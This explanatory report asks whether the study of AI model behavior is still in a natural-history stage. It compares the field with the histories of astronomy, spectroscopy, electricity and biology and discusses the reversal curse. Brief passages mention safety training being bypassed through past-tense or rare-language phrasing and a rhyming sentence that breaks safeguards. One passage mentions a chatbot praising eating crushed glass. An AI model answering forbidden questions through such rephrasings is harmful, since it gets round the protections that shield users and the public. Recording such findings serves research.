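# Is the empirical study of AI model behavior still in a natural-history stage?

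## What the study of model behavior is, and what the question asks

The empirical study of AI model behavior is a young field that investigates what trained AI models output, under which conditions and how regularly. Model behavior here means the regularities in these outputs, as distinct from the models' internal workings. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model questions and tasks, vary the wording or setting, and record the responses. They have recorded thousands of effects this way and found a few quantitative regularities among them.

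Many sciences have gone through a natural-history stage, in which people mainly observe, collect and classify, and have few general laws or shared explanations. Researchers disagree about whether the study of model behavior is at that stage now. The answer matters to anyone who has to rely on these models, because a good theory would let them predict what the next model will do, rather than only catalogue what past models have done.

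### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2023), gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ____". A model might give "sugar" a higher probability than "salt", and "salt" a higher probability than "soap". To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

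The probabilities the model outputs depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. BERT, a leading model of 2018, had over 100 million parameters, and large models a few years later had billions.

The parameters start at random values, so at first the predictions are worthless. Training improves them by scoring the model on real text. The score is the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions, and lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens the usual formula is

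*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "sugar" and the model gave "sugar" a probability of 0.6, that token adds about 0.5 to the sum. A model that gave it only 0.01 would incur about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

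*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the parameters, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss and *η* for the size of the step. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns a broad base of information from text collected across the internet, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts this base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on the preferences of human raters or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

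Much post-training aims at alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They define misalignment as the propensity to use them in ways that conflict with these. The relevant intentions may be the developer's, the user's or society's, depending on the context. A claim that a model is aligned is therefore about how it tends to behave, including in situations that nobody has tried yet.

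Developers' aims are a poor guide to how a model behaves. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would need, collects cases in which safety training was easily weakened or bypassed. Further training on harmless data weakened it in some models. Others answered forbidden questions that were phrased in the past tense or in a language rare in the training data.

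### Why people have to observe what people have built

Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down how the model should resolve a pronoun or plan a paragraph. The model's strategies for solving problems form during training. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, says that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

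Such a system is called inscrutable even though its makers can read every number in it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that anyone running the training can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because these ingredients interact in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. Trott locates the difficulty in what it means to explain something. Anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how a model will respond to the coffee sentence, but an explanation has to cover how it will respond to a whole class of sentences, and that calculation does not.

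Some people doubt that this research is worthwhile. Trott reports the objection that language models are tools, not natural kinds, so experimenting on them is like experimenting on toaster ovens. He answers that someone knows how a toaster oven works because someone designed it on known principles. If people had wired one together by accident and it had burnt their toast, they would have rushed to find out what was going on. I see no flaw in that answer, but it doesn't address another worry he reports, that findings about one model may be obsolete when the next appears.

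In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) answer that worry with the example of induction heads, small components that researchers found in the 2019 model GPT-2. These still matter for understanding its much larger successor GPT-4, while the benchmarks on which GPT-2 reached the ceiling do not. The example shows that how long a finding stays useful depends on what kind of finding it is, though one example can't show how much else carries over.

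### An "ersatz" natural science

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made an early comparison with natural science in a short essay for Communications of the ACM (2022). He wrote that artificial intelligence had always stood between engineering, which designs systems for a purpose, and science, which looks for regularities in what occurs naturally. In his view, part of the field was moving away from engineering because of large trained models, and the study of them seemed destined to become "a kind of natural science, even if an ersatz one".

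Kambhampati's examples came from the news of that spring. Some researchers playing with the image generator DALL-E thought it had developed a secret language. Others had found that the language model GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better if the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". A third model, PaLM, could supposedly explain jokes, and its makers had not known in advance that it might. Engineers do not normally celebrate such surprises, and Kambhampati joked that no civil engineer jumps for joy on finding that a bridge built to withstand a hurricane also levitates on alternate Saturdays.

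In his account, researchers were left to observe what the models seemed able to do, remove components to see what changed, and work out rough rules for getting good performance. He compared this to biology, where researchers try to understand organisms without proofs or guarantees. What they learn might let people adjust a system's behavior a little, as medicine does with the body. He also thought AI researchers had an advantage over biologists, because they study models in the laboratory and can intervene far more precisely than a biologist can in a living animal.

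The essay is an opinion piece built on anecdotes, and Kambhampati called PaLM's gift for jokes "alleged". The step-by-step prompt has held up better. Developers now train models to write out intermediate reasoning without any such prompt, and Bengio and colleagues credit this training with large gains in mathematics and other formal subjects. An observed oddity can thus become a standard technique within a few years, but showing that a technique works doesn't explain why it works.

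His point about laboratory access also needs qualifying, because it holds only for people who have the weights. A research agenda from Stanford University starts from the observation that AI is becoming more proprietary and opaque (*AI Behavioral Science*, 2025), so outside researchers have to infer what they can from inputs and outputs.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Researchers study language models at three levels, which they have named after older sciences. The physics of a model concerns how the loss falls over training as a whole, and how that depends on model size and the amount of data. Simon and colleagues hope for a mathematical theory at this level, which they call learning mechanics. The biology concerns the parts inside a trained model and what they do. The psychology concerns the model's outputs. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes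 studying these with behavioral experiments like those psychologists designed for people.

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A psychologist of models would put many such two-step questions to many models and count the errors. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead looked inside the model. They identified groups of internal features that correspond to "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and traced how activity in one group promoted activity in the next. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, at least on this prompt. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe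 their field as "pre-paradigmatic", still in search of the right abstractions.

The natural-history question mainly concerns the psychological level, since alignment and most of the recorded effects are about what models do. This level has widened as models have begun to act as agents that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) argues for studying what such agents do in practice rather than what their designers intended.

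The other two levels still matter, because explanations of behavior may have to come from them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) calls for combining behavioral experiments with work on internal mechanisms. It also warns that many experiments borrowed from psychology carry assumptions about human culture and experience that may not hold for a machine, and that the test questions may have appeared in a model's training data.

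### The argument and two replies

The case for saying that the field is still in a natural-history stage has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A field is in a natural-history stage if it mostly catalogues phenomena and lacks laws and shared explanations.
2. The study of model behavior mostly catalogues phenomena and lacks laws and shared explanations.
3. So the study of model behavior is in a natural-history stage.

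The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them.

Researchers in the field support the second premise. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training, but rarely commit themselves beforehand to what it will do. Biecek and colleagues complain that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, show whether a model performs but not why it succeeds or fails. Both groups are calling for a new kind of research, which gives them some reason to describe the current kind unfavorably. The judgment of Simon and colleagues therefore carries more weight, because they are confident that a theory is coming and still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science".

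One reply is that the second premise is already false, because the field has scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or performance to its size, data or compute. Biderman and colleagues name them as a notable exception to their own complaint, since developers can predict a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and compute budget, and they use these predictions to plan expensive training runs. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws beside the laws of Kepler and Boyle.

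A defender of the premise can accept all this and still deny that it settles the question. Loss is an average over many predictions, and the behavior that worries people may be rare and specific. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post about the physics and biology of models, argued that if one rhyming sentence can break a leading model's safeguards, an explanation that averages everything into a single quantity will miss it. The dispute is then about whether a law about loss is a law about behavior, and how far researchers can extend such laws. Biderman and colleagues cite successes in predicting some benchmark scores, and early work on predicting memorization and social bias.

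The other reply disputes only the first premise. Some mature sciences have few laws, so a lack of laws may not show that a science is immature. Evolutionary biology is the usual example. Biderman and colleagues contrast the precise equations of physics with the theory of natural selection, which is less exact but still supports reliable inferences. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that some insect must pollinate it, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

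The strength of this objection depends on how one reads the first premise. If a lack of laws were enough to put a field in the natural-history stage, evolutionary biology would be in it, which is absurd. But the premise also requires a lack of shared explanations, and evolutionary biology has one in natural selection. On that reading the premise survives the example, and those who think the study of model behavior has matured would have to name an explanation that does for language models some of what natural selection does for orchids and moths.

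## What a natural-history stage is, and how other sciences left it

Natural history once meant any organized collection of facts about nature, so a list of hot things counted as much as a list of plants. In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon proposed rebuilding all knowledge, starting with natural histories of winds, heat, density and many other subjects. These would be the raw material for induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to general truths.

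The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* describes how Bacon meant to use natural histories. To find out what heat is, the investigator draws up three tables. The first lists hot things, such as the sun's rays. The second lists similar things without heat, such as the moon's rays. Since moonlight is light without heat, heat cannot consist of light. The third compares things that have more or less heat, so the investigator can reject anything that increases while heat decreases. Whatever remains is the nature of heat. Bacon thought that once the histories were complete, the rest of science would take only a few years.

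The collections made in the seventeenth century did not turn out that way. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, calls the result a "morass". Collectors listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complex for any theory for a long time. They also left things out. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical, although it was caused by electrical repulsion.

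Kuhn argues that these collectors lacked a paradigm, an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work. Without one, all facts seem about equally relevant, and people gather whichever are easiest to find. Recent historians are kinder to Bacon himself, who ran experiments to test theories and even used a control group. But Kuhn was criticizing what a whole literature achieved collectively, and one person's careful experiments don't refute that criticism.

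In *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858), William Whewell held that after collecting, every science must first find laws of phenomena, which state what happens, and should then go on to theories of causes, which state why. He had also tried to bring order to mineralogy, which Aleta Quinn's *Whewell on Classification and Consilience* (2017) describes as a confused science at the time. His test for a sound kind, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *William Whewell*, was whether general assertions about its members are possible. Mammals are a sound kind because an animal that suckles its young will almost certainly have hair as well, whereas we can infer almost nothing else about an animal from its being white.

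Researchers without a theory can still experiment methodically. Friedrich Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, called this exploratory experimentation. Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced the same term independently, as Beauchemin and Staley note. According to Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Steinle's experimenter systematically varies the conditions, looks for if-then regularities, revises concepts that do not fit, and tries to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. Burian saw a similar approach in the work of the biologist Jean Brachet, who disturbed the normal operations of cells and looked for correlations between the presence of nucleic acids and the changes that followed.

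Researchers doing such work may first have to find words for their results. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to Steinle's book on early electromagnetism, describes what happened after Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Other researchers easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe it. The apparatus was only a battery, a wire and a needle, but a description often ran to half a page because the familiar concepts of attraction and repulsion did not seem to fit.

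Labeling research "exploratory" does not guarantee its quality. Feest and Devezer (2025) complain that the term, as used in research about research, gives no guidance for telling fruitful explorations of data from harmful ones.

Research at the natural-history stage can therefore be rigorous and produce many discoveries. Such a field lacks laws and shared explanations, which are easiest to see in sciences that later acquired them.

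### Planets: Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Starting in the 1570s, the Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe spent more than twenty years recording the positions of stars and planets. He had no telescope, but his large instruments were usually accurate to a couple of arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Astronomers had made tables of the planets since antiquity, but Brahe's were much more exact.

Johannes Kepler inherited the records and spent years trying to fit them. His best model with a circular orbit put Mars as much as eight arcminutes from where Brahe had seen it. Less exact records would have hidden the mismatch. Kepler gave up circles and found that an ellipse fitted. Whewell considered this more than a summary of the observations, because Kepler had to add the idea of the ellipse to them.

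In 1619 Kepler published a rule that connects the planets with one another, his third law. If *T* is the time a planet takes to go round the sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the sun, in units of the earth's distance, then

*T*² = *a*³

For Mars, *a* is 1.524. Raising that to the power 1.5 gives about 1.88 years, which matches the planet's actual orbital period of 687 days. The law also held for Uranus, a planet unknown in Kepler's time that William Herschel discovered in 1781. Uranus is 19.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, which gives a period of about 84 years, again matching the actual one.

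Kepler had no satisfactory explanation for the rule. Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687, and for a circular orbit of radius *r* the derivation is short. A body that goes round the circle in time *T* needs an acceleration toward the center of 4π²*r*/*T*². Gravity provides an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the mass of the sun and *G* is a constant. Setting the two equal gives

*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³

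This is Kepler's law with its constant explained. The constant depends on the mass of the central body, so Jupiter's moons should follow the same rule with a different constant, and they do. Newton's theory also implies that no planet obeys the law exactly, because the planets attract one another.

Kepler's third law was weak evidence for Newton's theory, because Newton had used it to arrive at the force. The stronger evidence was that the same force also accounted for the tides, the earth's bulge at the equator and the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the earth's axis. Whewell called this a consilience of inductions, in which a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts also explains, without adjustment, facts of a different kind.

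### Spectral lines: Balmer and Bohr

A glowing gas gives off light of only certain wavelengths, which a prism spreads into separate bright lines. From about 1860 chemists and physicists catalogued these lines. Each element has its own set, so they could use the catalogue to identify the elements in a flame or a star, although nobody knew why an element produced those particular lines.

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four visible lines of hydrogen that the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured:

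*λ* = 364.56 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4)

Here *λ* is the wavelength in nanometers (billionths of a meter) and *n* is a whole number from 3 upward.

| *n* | Balmer's formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

Balmer calculated the next line, for *n* = 7, at about 397 nm before he knew that anyone had measured it. A colleague then told him that astronomers had found that line and several more in starlight, and the formula fitted those too. But Balmer had obtained the number 364.56 only by fitting, and he could not explain why it had that value.

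Niels Bohr gave one in 1913. He assumed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, those whose angular momentum is a whole number *n* times *h*/2π, where *h* is Planck's constant. Each permitted orbit then has a fixed energy of −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. When the electron drops from orbit *n* to orbit 2, the atom emits the difference as light:

*hc*/*λ* = 13.6 eV × (1/4 − 1/*n*²)

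where *c* is the speed of light. For *n* = 3 the difference is 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to 656 nm. Solving the equation for *λ* gives Balmer's formula. Bohr could now calculate its constant from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, which physicists had measured without using hydrogen's lines. His result was about 6 percent off, within the uncertainty of those measurements.

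The model also explained a series of lines in starlight that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen. Bohr argued that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and experimenters soon confirmed this in the laboratory. The model failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. In the 1920s physicists replaced it with quantum mechanics, which keeps Bohr's energies for hydrogen but not his orbits. His explanation moved the field forward even though part of it was wrong.

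### Electricity: from Dufay to Coulomb

Early research on electricity consisted largely of lists. Since William Gilbert's work of 1600, experimenters had recorded which substances attract light objects when rubbed and which do not. In the 1730s the French chemist Charles Dufay tested every material he could get, after warming and drying it as much as he could. He moved one substance after another from the negative list to the positive one, until metals were the only significant exception among those he could rub. His tests showed that nearly all matter has this property, which had been known in only a few materials.

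Dufay then turned to repulsion, which some experimenters had reported and others denied. He showed that it persisted when he changed the surroundings, and he kept a scrap of gold leaf floating in the air above an electrified glass tube. A second piece of electrified glass also repelled the leaf, but a piece of electrified resin attracted it, which baffled him. After many more trials he concluded that there are two electricities, which he named vitreous, after glass, and resinous. Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different electricities attract. The historian Bycroft argues that Dufay valued such strange facts because they helped him find new regularities and correct hypotheses.

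Whewell records that in 1747 Benjamin Franklin and his friends in Philadelphia distinguished two electrical conditions and thought the distinction was new, although Dufay had already made it.

Around that time, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of what electricity is as important experimenters. One group thought of it as a fluid that runs through conductors, and some of them tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Franklin's theory explained the jar, and this success persuaded most of the field, although the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

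With the basics agreed, researchers could concentrate on measuring. In 1785 Charles Coulomb hung a needle with a small charged ball at one end from a thin wire, placed a second charged ball near it, and measured the force between them by the twist of the wire. When the balls stood 36 degrees apart, the twist was 36 degrees. To bring them to 18 degrees apart he had to raise it to 144 degrees. Half the distance meant four times the force, as in the law that now carries his name:

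*F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂/*r*²

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Kuhn argues that Coulomb succeeded because he already believed that particles of electric fluid act on one another at a distance. He designed his apparatus to measure that force.

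Physicists used better concepts and a better instrument to establish the law long before they agreed on what electricity is. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two fluids in place of Franklin's one, and electricians soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two theories. In 1858 Whewell still saw no proof that the fluids existed. This history complicates Biderman and colleagues' claim that phases of intervention without understanding end when someone articulates the hidden mechanisms.

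### Living things: Linnaeus and Darwin

From 1735, the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus sorted plants into classes mainly by their stamens, the male parts of the flower, and he later gave every species a two-part name. These names let botanists in different countries be sure they were discussing the same plant. But counting stamens grouped together plants with little else in common. Later naturalists compared many features at once and found that species fall into groups within groups, a pattern that did not depend on any single feature. For example, lions are cats, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are mammals.

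Charles Darwin explained this pattern in 1859. If species descend from common ancestors, those that share a recent ancestor will resemble each other more closely than those that share only a remote one. A branching family tree therefore produces groups within groups. Natural selection, the greater success of individuals with useful inherited differences, explained why organisms suit their surroundings. The theory also explained facts unrelated to classifying specimens, such as why island species resemble those of the nearest mainland.

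Much of the old catalogue survived, but biologists now read it as a record of ancestry. They gained few laws, and none as exact as Kepler's. Even so, the theory supports risky predictions, such as Darwin's long-tongued moth. Paleontologists looking for an animal intermediate between fish and four-legged creatures worked out that it should be in rocks about 375 million years old. They searched rocks of that age in Arctic Canada and in 2004 found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with wrist-like bones in its fins.

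### Five marks of leaving the stage

The same kinds of change recur in these histories, though not always in the same order. They suggest five signs that a field is leaving the natural-history stage. The list is this report's own synthesis, and the last three signs draw heavily on Whewell.

1. *Reproducible phenomena.* Independent researchers who follow the same description get the same effect, and the effect persists when incidental details change. Dufay established this for electrical repulsion.
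2. *Sound shared measures.* Researchers use the same quantities, different ways of measuring a quantity agree (as the makers of thermometers had to show for temperature), and the measurements are exact enough to expose a wrong hypothesis. Brahe's tables did this for circular orbits.
3. *Regularities that predict new cases.* Someone states a rule and applies it to cases that played no part in finding it, and the rule holds within a stated margin of error. Balmer's seventh line is an example.
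4. *Explanation of those regularities.* Researchers can derive the rule from assumptions that they can check in other ways, and can work out where the rule should fail. Newton did both for Kepler's third law.
5. *Prediction of new kinds of phenomena.* The explanation, without adjustment, leads to correct conclusions about an effect of a kind that it was not designed for. Newton's theory of gravity did so for the precession of the equinoxes.

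Natural history can include reproducible phenomena and sound measures, as Brahe's astronomical tables did. A field begins to leave the natural-history stage when it finds regularities that predict new cases, or an explanation that most of its researchers accept. Biology gained such an explanation without exact rules. Spectroscopy had partly left the stage between 1885 and 1913, when it had an excellent rule for hydrogen but could not explain why the rule worked.

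The marks can also apply to one part of a field and not another. After 1885 there was a formula for hydrogen's spectral lines, while the spectrum of iron was still a list of lines. The change can take decades. Kuhn dates the change in the study of electricity only to some time between 1740 and 1780.

### Is there really such a stage?

The first premise of the opening section's argument relies on the idea of a natural-history stage. One objection is that all observation involves theory, so no field ever went through a stage of merely cataloguing. Kuhn held that nobody can interpret a natural history without some theoretical beliefs, which guide what to select and how to judge it. Whewell thought the difference between fact and theory was only relative. For example, Mars's elliptical orbit was a theory to Kepler, who was trying to fit the observations, and a fact to Newton, who was trying to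 explain it.

This is right about observation, but the premise requires only that a field lack general laws and shared explanations, and a field can lack those while being full of assumptions. Steinle separates concepts, empirical laws and theories for a similar reason. In his example, finding regularities in spectral lines is different from explaining them by quantum mechanics. Dufay knew the theories of his day about invisible electrical streams but set them aside while he looked for rules.

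The objection does refute Bacon's hope that laws will follow once the tables are full. Kuhn argues that neither Coulomb's law nor Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, came from measurements made with no theory in mind.

Another objection is that mature sciences keep collecting. In genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, one instrument can compare the activity of thousands of genes at once. Franklin (2005) argues in *Exploratory Experiments* that such "wide" instruments can lead biologists from testing hypotheses toward exploration, because exploring is more efficient. Kuhn lists measuring wavelengths and boiling points among the ordinary work of mature sciences, and counts Brahe among the scientists who became famous for precision rather than new discoveries.

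The objection shows that the amount of collecting is a poor test, which is why none of the five marks includes it. A field's stage depends on what it has besides its collected observations. A biologist who compares gene activity in two tissues, for example, already knows what genes are and how cells use them, and can use that knowledge to interpret the readings.

Elliott's example of nanotoxicology, the study of harm from extremely small particles, is less clear-cut. In 2005 a group of experts recommended recording 15 characteristics of such particles, from their shape to how the material was stored, because nobody knew which ones best predicted harm. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, but for these particles surface area seemed to matter more. So researchers were still unsure what to measure, even though they could draw on mature chemistry and cell biology. A new field can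 therefore be in a natural-history stage even when it grows out of advanced sciences. The study of language models, which grew out of computer science and statistics, may be another example.

The hardest objection to answer is that all four histories are successes. Anyone who looks only at fields that matured will find a path to maturity. Other fields stalled, at least for a time. Biderman and colleagues mention medicine before germ theory, early aviation, and behaviorist psychology as fields where people got results without understanding the causes. Kuhn thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. False theories can also predict well. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses by assuming that the planets move on epicycles, circles whose centers move on other circles. Chemists correctly predicted many reactions by assuming that burning bodies give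 off a substance called phlogiston. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets also made some correct predictions before it failed.

These failures show which of the marks a false theory can have. The epicycle and phlogiston theories both predicted new cases of familiar kinds, but according to Whewell, they broke down when new kinds of fact came in. Astronomers had to add more circles for each newly discovered irregularity, and once chemists began to weigh things carefully, some had to suppose that phlogiston made bodies lighter. Predicting new kinds of phenomena is therefore much better evidence for a theory than predicting new cases of familiar kinds.

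Whewell went too far when he claimed that no hypothesis with this kind of success had ever turned out false. One of his favorite examples was the wave theory of light, which in his day included an ether, the supposed medium for the waves. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the idea that light is a wave. This kind of success shows that a theory is right about something important, but not that every part of it is right.

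Another, narrower worry is that all four cases concern things nobody built. Simon and colleagues point to steam engines, which came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it. The theory went on to explain much more than engines. This makes it harder to argue that artifacts cannot lead to general laws, but it is another example of a science that succeeded.

Four chosen cases cannot show how often fields that collect facts go on to find laws. The histories therefore do not justify expecting another stage to follow, even though the word "stage" suggests one. The five marks can help establish what stage a field is in now, which is all the first premise requires.

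## What counts as a phenomenon in model behavior

A field leaving the natural-history stage has reproducible phenomena and sound shared measures. Checking whether the study of model behavior has them requires a way to tell a phenomenon from a stray observation.

### Data and phenomena

Lead melts at about 327 °C, but a single thermometer reading isn't enough to establish this. Readings differ slightly because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the instrument and how quickly the observer notices that melting has begun. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. Chemists estimate the melting point from the readings, usually by averaging, and no reading has to equal the average. A theory of lead's structure can explain why the metal melts near 327 °C, but no theory could explain why a particular reading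 was 327.3 °C.

A phenomenon should show up under different procedures, while data are specific to the setting that produced them. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found evidence of an effect called weak neutral currents in roughly 100 of 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. An American laboratory found evidence of the same effect in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. If an effect appears under only one very specialized procedure, scientists suspect it is an artifact, created by the procedure itself.

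One odd reply from a chatbot is a datum that depends on the exact wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the version of the model and the random choice of tokens. Trott thinks a screenshot of such a reply can be informative, but he objects to treating it as proof that a model has or lacks some general ability. In his example, ChatGPT praised the benefits of eating crushed glass. The reply shows that the model could give dangerous advice, but not how often it did so or what caused it.

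Some philosophers doubt that phenomena are simply there to be found. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argues that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena, because any data set fits infinitely many patterns, each with its own amount of leftover noise. The readings for lead, for example, fit a flat line but also countless wavy ones.

Researchers do have to choose which patterns to study. Biderman and colleagues note that anyone who averages over several training runs implicitly treats the differences between runs as noise, and another researcher might want to explain those differences. But even after researchers specify a pattern, new data can fail to show it.

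### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" often do not learn "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning several sizes of GPT-3 on invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

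When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50 percent of the time. When the order was reversed, it was right at most 0.1 percent of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. The pattern held for four sizes of GPT-3, with three fine-tuning runs each, and for Llama, a model from another family. But when the fact was in the prompt, models could easily reverse it.

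A test with questions about real celebrities gave weaker evidence. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative.

Other researchers soon found the effect by different methods, as Bogen and Woodward would require of a phenomenon. One group trained models from scratch on synthetic facts. Another estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's outputs and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones.

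Later experiments showed that the effect depends on how a model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods directly, using models that learned facts of the form "A > B" and then had to supply A when given B.

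| Training method | Abstract relations | Nonsense words | Fictional celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Fill in hidden words, using the text on both sides | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Predict the next token, after a copy with hidden words | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Either hidden-word method, but never hiding A | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row suggests that the curse occurs because a model learns to produce A from B only if its training sometimes requires it to predict A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result, that in a simplified model, training on the forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero.

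The original slogan also needs correcting because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Every dog is an animal, for example, but not every animal is a dog. A proper test uses the correct inverse, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of".

With these corrections, the phenomenon is that models trained only to predict the next token fail to recall a fact in reverse order if their training data states it in only one order and the prompt doesn't contain it. This claim is narrower than the original one about language models in general, and much better supported. The phenomenon meets the first mark of leaving the natural-history stage about as well as Dufay's electrical repulsion did.

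### Behavior as a prediction about outputs

Few recorded effects have such a careful statement. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, propose a general form for one. They treat a model as a function that takes an input and some randomness and returns an output:

*M*: *X* × *R* → *Y*

A behavior is then a simpler function, from the same inputs to some feature of the output:

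*B*: *X* → *F*

For example, *B* might take a prompt and predict whether the model's reply will get stuck in a loop, repeating one phrase over and over. Its score is the mutual information between the prediction and the output, which is the number of bits that the prediction reveals about what the model will write:

*I*(*M*; *B*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *B*)

Here *H*(*M*) is the uncertainty about the output, measured in bits, and *H*(*M* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known.

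Suppose that half of all prompts lead to loops, and count only what the prediction reveals about looping. The uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit, as with a fair coin. A perfect predictor removes all of it and scores 1 bit. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, for loops and non-loops alike, leaves an uncertainty of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and so scores about 0.53. Being wrong a tenth of the time costs almost half of the information.

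A high score is not enough for an explanation, since a complete copy of the model would predict its outputs perfectly and explain nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also favor rules that are short to state. They look for the behavior that minimizes

|*C*(*B*)| + *α* *H*(*M* | *B*)

where |*C*(*B*)| is the length of the rule when written in code and *α* sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts.

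The score also depends on which prompts people use. If only 1 percent of prompts led to loops, a perfect predictor would score 0.08 bits. The formula would therefore rank a perfect prediction of a rare but disastrous behavior below a mediocre prediction of a common one. The definition is still useful because it requires researchers to specify the inputs, the feature and the accuracy of the prediction.

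### The Newformer and the limits of benchmarks

Holtzman and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a company releases the Newformer, a model that has an entirely new architecture and beats existing models on the vast majority of benchmarks. Nobody can afford to retrain it, and smaller versions behave differently. Many methods for examining the insides of Transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models at the time, would not work on it.

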